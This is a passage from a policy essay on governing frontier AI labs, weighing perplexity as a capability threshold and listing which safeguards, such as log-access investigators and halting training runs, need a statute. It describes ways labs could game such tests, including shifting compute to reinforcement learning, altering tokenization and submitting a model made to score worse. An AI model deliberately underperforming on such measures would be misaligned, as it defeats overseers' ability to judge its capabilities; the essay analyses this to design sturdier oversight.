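Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives each correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four options every time. A model that gives two correct pieces probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4.

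This measure is appealing because it is a single number, takes little compute to calculate, and keeps changing as models improve, whereas models eventually get nearly everything right on an ordinary exam. Labs can also calculate it during pretraining, before they turn the model into a product.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

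His first and last objections are closely connected. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Suppose labs need extra safeguards for any model with a perplexity below 5. One lab's model scores 5.2 after months of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, and another lab's model scores 4.8 with none. The rule would require extra safeguards for the second model but not the first, which may be much more dangerous. Labs would quickly learn to avoid the safeguards by putting more of their computing power into reinforcement learning.

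A lab might also game its perplexity score by changing how its model splits text into pieces. Suppose a model gives a whole sentence a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰. If the model splits the sentence into 10 pieces, its perplexity is 2⁴, or 16. If it splits the sentence into 20 pieces, its perplexity is 2², or 4. Measuring per character instead of per piece prevents this. It is harder to stop a lab from submitting a version of its model made to predict the test passages badly, which it might do because under a limit the lab wants a worse score.

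Kaplan seems right that perplexity alone would be a poor limit. It could still be useful as one of several measures, with extra safeguards required whenever a model passes the threshold on any of them. This rule would sometimes burden a harmless model, but a lab would find it much harder to game every measure than to game one.

There is no evidence that OpenAI chose perplexity because it favours OpenAI, or that Anthropic objects because it doesn't favour Anthropic. This falls far short of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, and an open argument with published figures is much healthier than the private letter that shut Hydrolevel out of the boiler market. OpenAI and Google could publish their figures too, calculated in the same way, so that everyone could see which labs each proposed threshold would bind before the vote.

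Competition between the labs is a partial safeguard, since Anthropic has a reason to expose a measure that favors OpenAI, but it fails when the members' interests agree. All three founding labs sell access to models whose weights they keep private, so none of them has much reason to object to a test that is unfair to open-weight developers. They also wouldn't gain by proposing a precaution that costs them all more than it saves them, like the second practice in the ten-firm example. People with no stake in any lab need a vote on those questions.

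### Which safeguards need a law

SAFA could use contracts to copy some of the safeguards from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Others need a statute, because the labs cannot give a private body power over companies that never agreed to it.

| Safeguard elsewhere | Counterpart for AI | Does it need a statute? |
|---|---|---|
| INPO's plant inspections | Permanent inspectors inside each lab | No |
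| INPO's grades, read out to chief executives | Published grades, sent to each lab's board | No |
| Random auditors in Gujarat | SAFA assigns and pays the auditors | No |
| The insurer's pressure to join INPO | Insurers ask for SAFA membership | No, if each insurer decides alone |
| Public governors at FINRA | Outsiders hold most of the votes | No, but founders could reverse it |
| NASA's confidential reports | Lab employees report hazards to an outside body | Only to protect them from penalties |
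| NTSB investigations | Investigators can demand logs and publish their findings | Yes |
| Shared payments after a nuclear accident | Frontier labs share the cost of a catastrophe | Yes, to cover every lab |
| Duty to disclose flight-control systems | Labs disclose agents that can act outside a test environment | Yes |
| NRC's power to close a plant | An agency can halt a training run or release | Yes |
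| FINRA's compulsory membership | Developers above a capability threshold must join | Yes |

The stalled executive order would not have fully replaced a statute. A president can attach conditions to government purchases and tell agencies how to use powers they already have, but generally cannot create new fines for private companies. The next president could also revoke the order.

Some of the voluntary safeguards could build on work already under way. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) announced in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that a committee it accredits was drafting a framework for the most advanced AI systems, with participation open to government, academia, civil society and industry. SAFA could adopt that committee's text and concentrate on checking whether labs follow it, so that its founders would not be writing their own rules. However,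 consensus among so many groups may take longer than the labs are willing to wait.

An independent investigator would be the most useful of the legal safeguards that do not involve licensing models. AI agents leave detailed logs, which are more like the radar records from Reagan airport than a pilot's memory. A lab could keep and share these logs voluntarily, but it would be deciding what to reveal when it had the strongest reason to hide something. An investigator with a legal right to the logs could find out whether the hacks at OpenAI and Anthropic had a common cause. If so, other labs could fix it before it affected them.

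Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to go further. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers should advise on safety standards but not set them alone, and that the standards should be mandatory. In ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a public regulator writes the standards, and the government can step in when they can't keep up with an imminent threat. Courts would promptly review any use of this emergency power to guard against misuse by officials. The power would be similar to the NRC's power to close a reactor.

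ARI's blueprint also says that standards can never fall below a level already set. This rule would have stopped the labs from quietly weakening a pledge to pause, but it could also make a flawed test hard to replace. If a regulator had adopted perplexity as its limit and then found that labs were gaming it, the labs might argue that any replacement lowered the standard. A better rule would protect the level of safety but let the regulator change the test, provided someone outside the labs judged the new test at least as strict.
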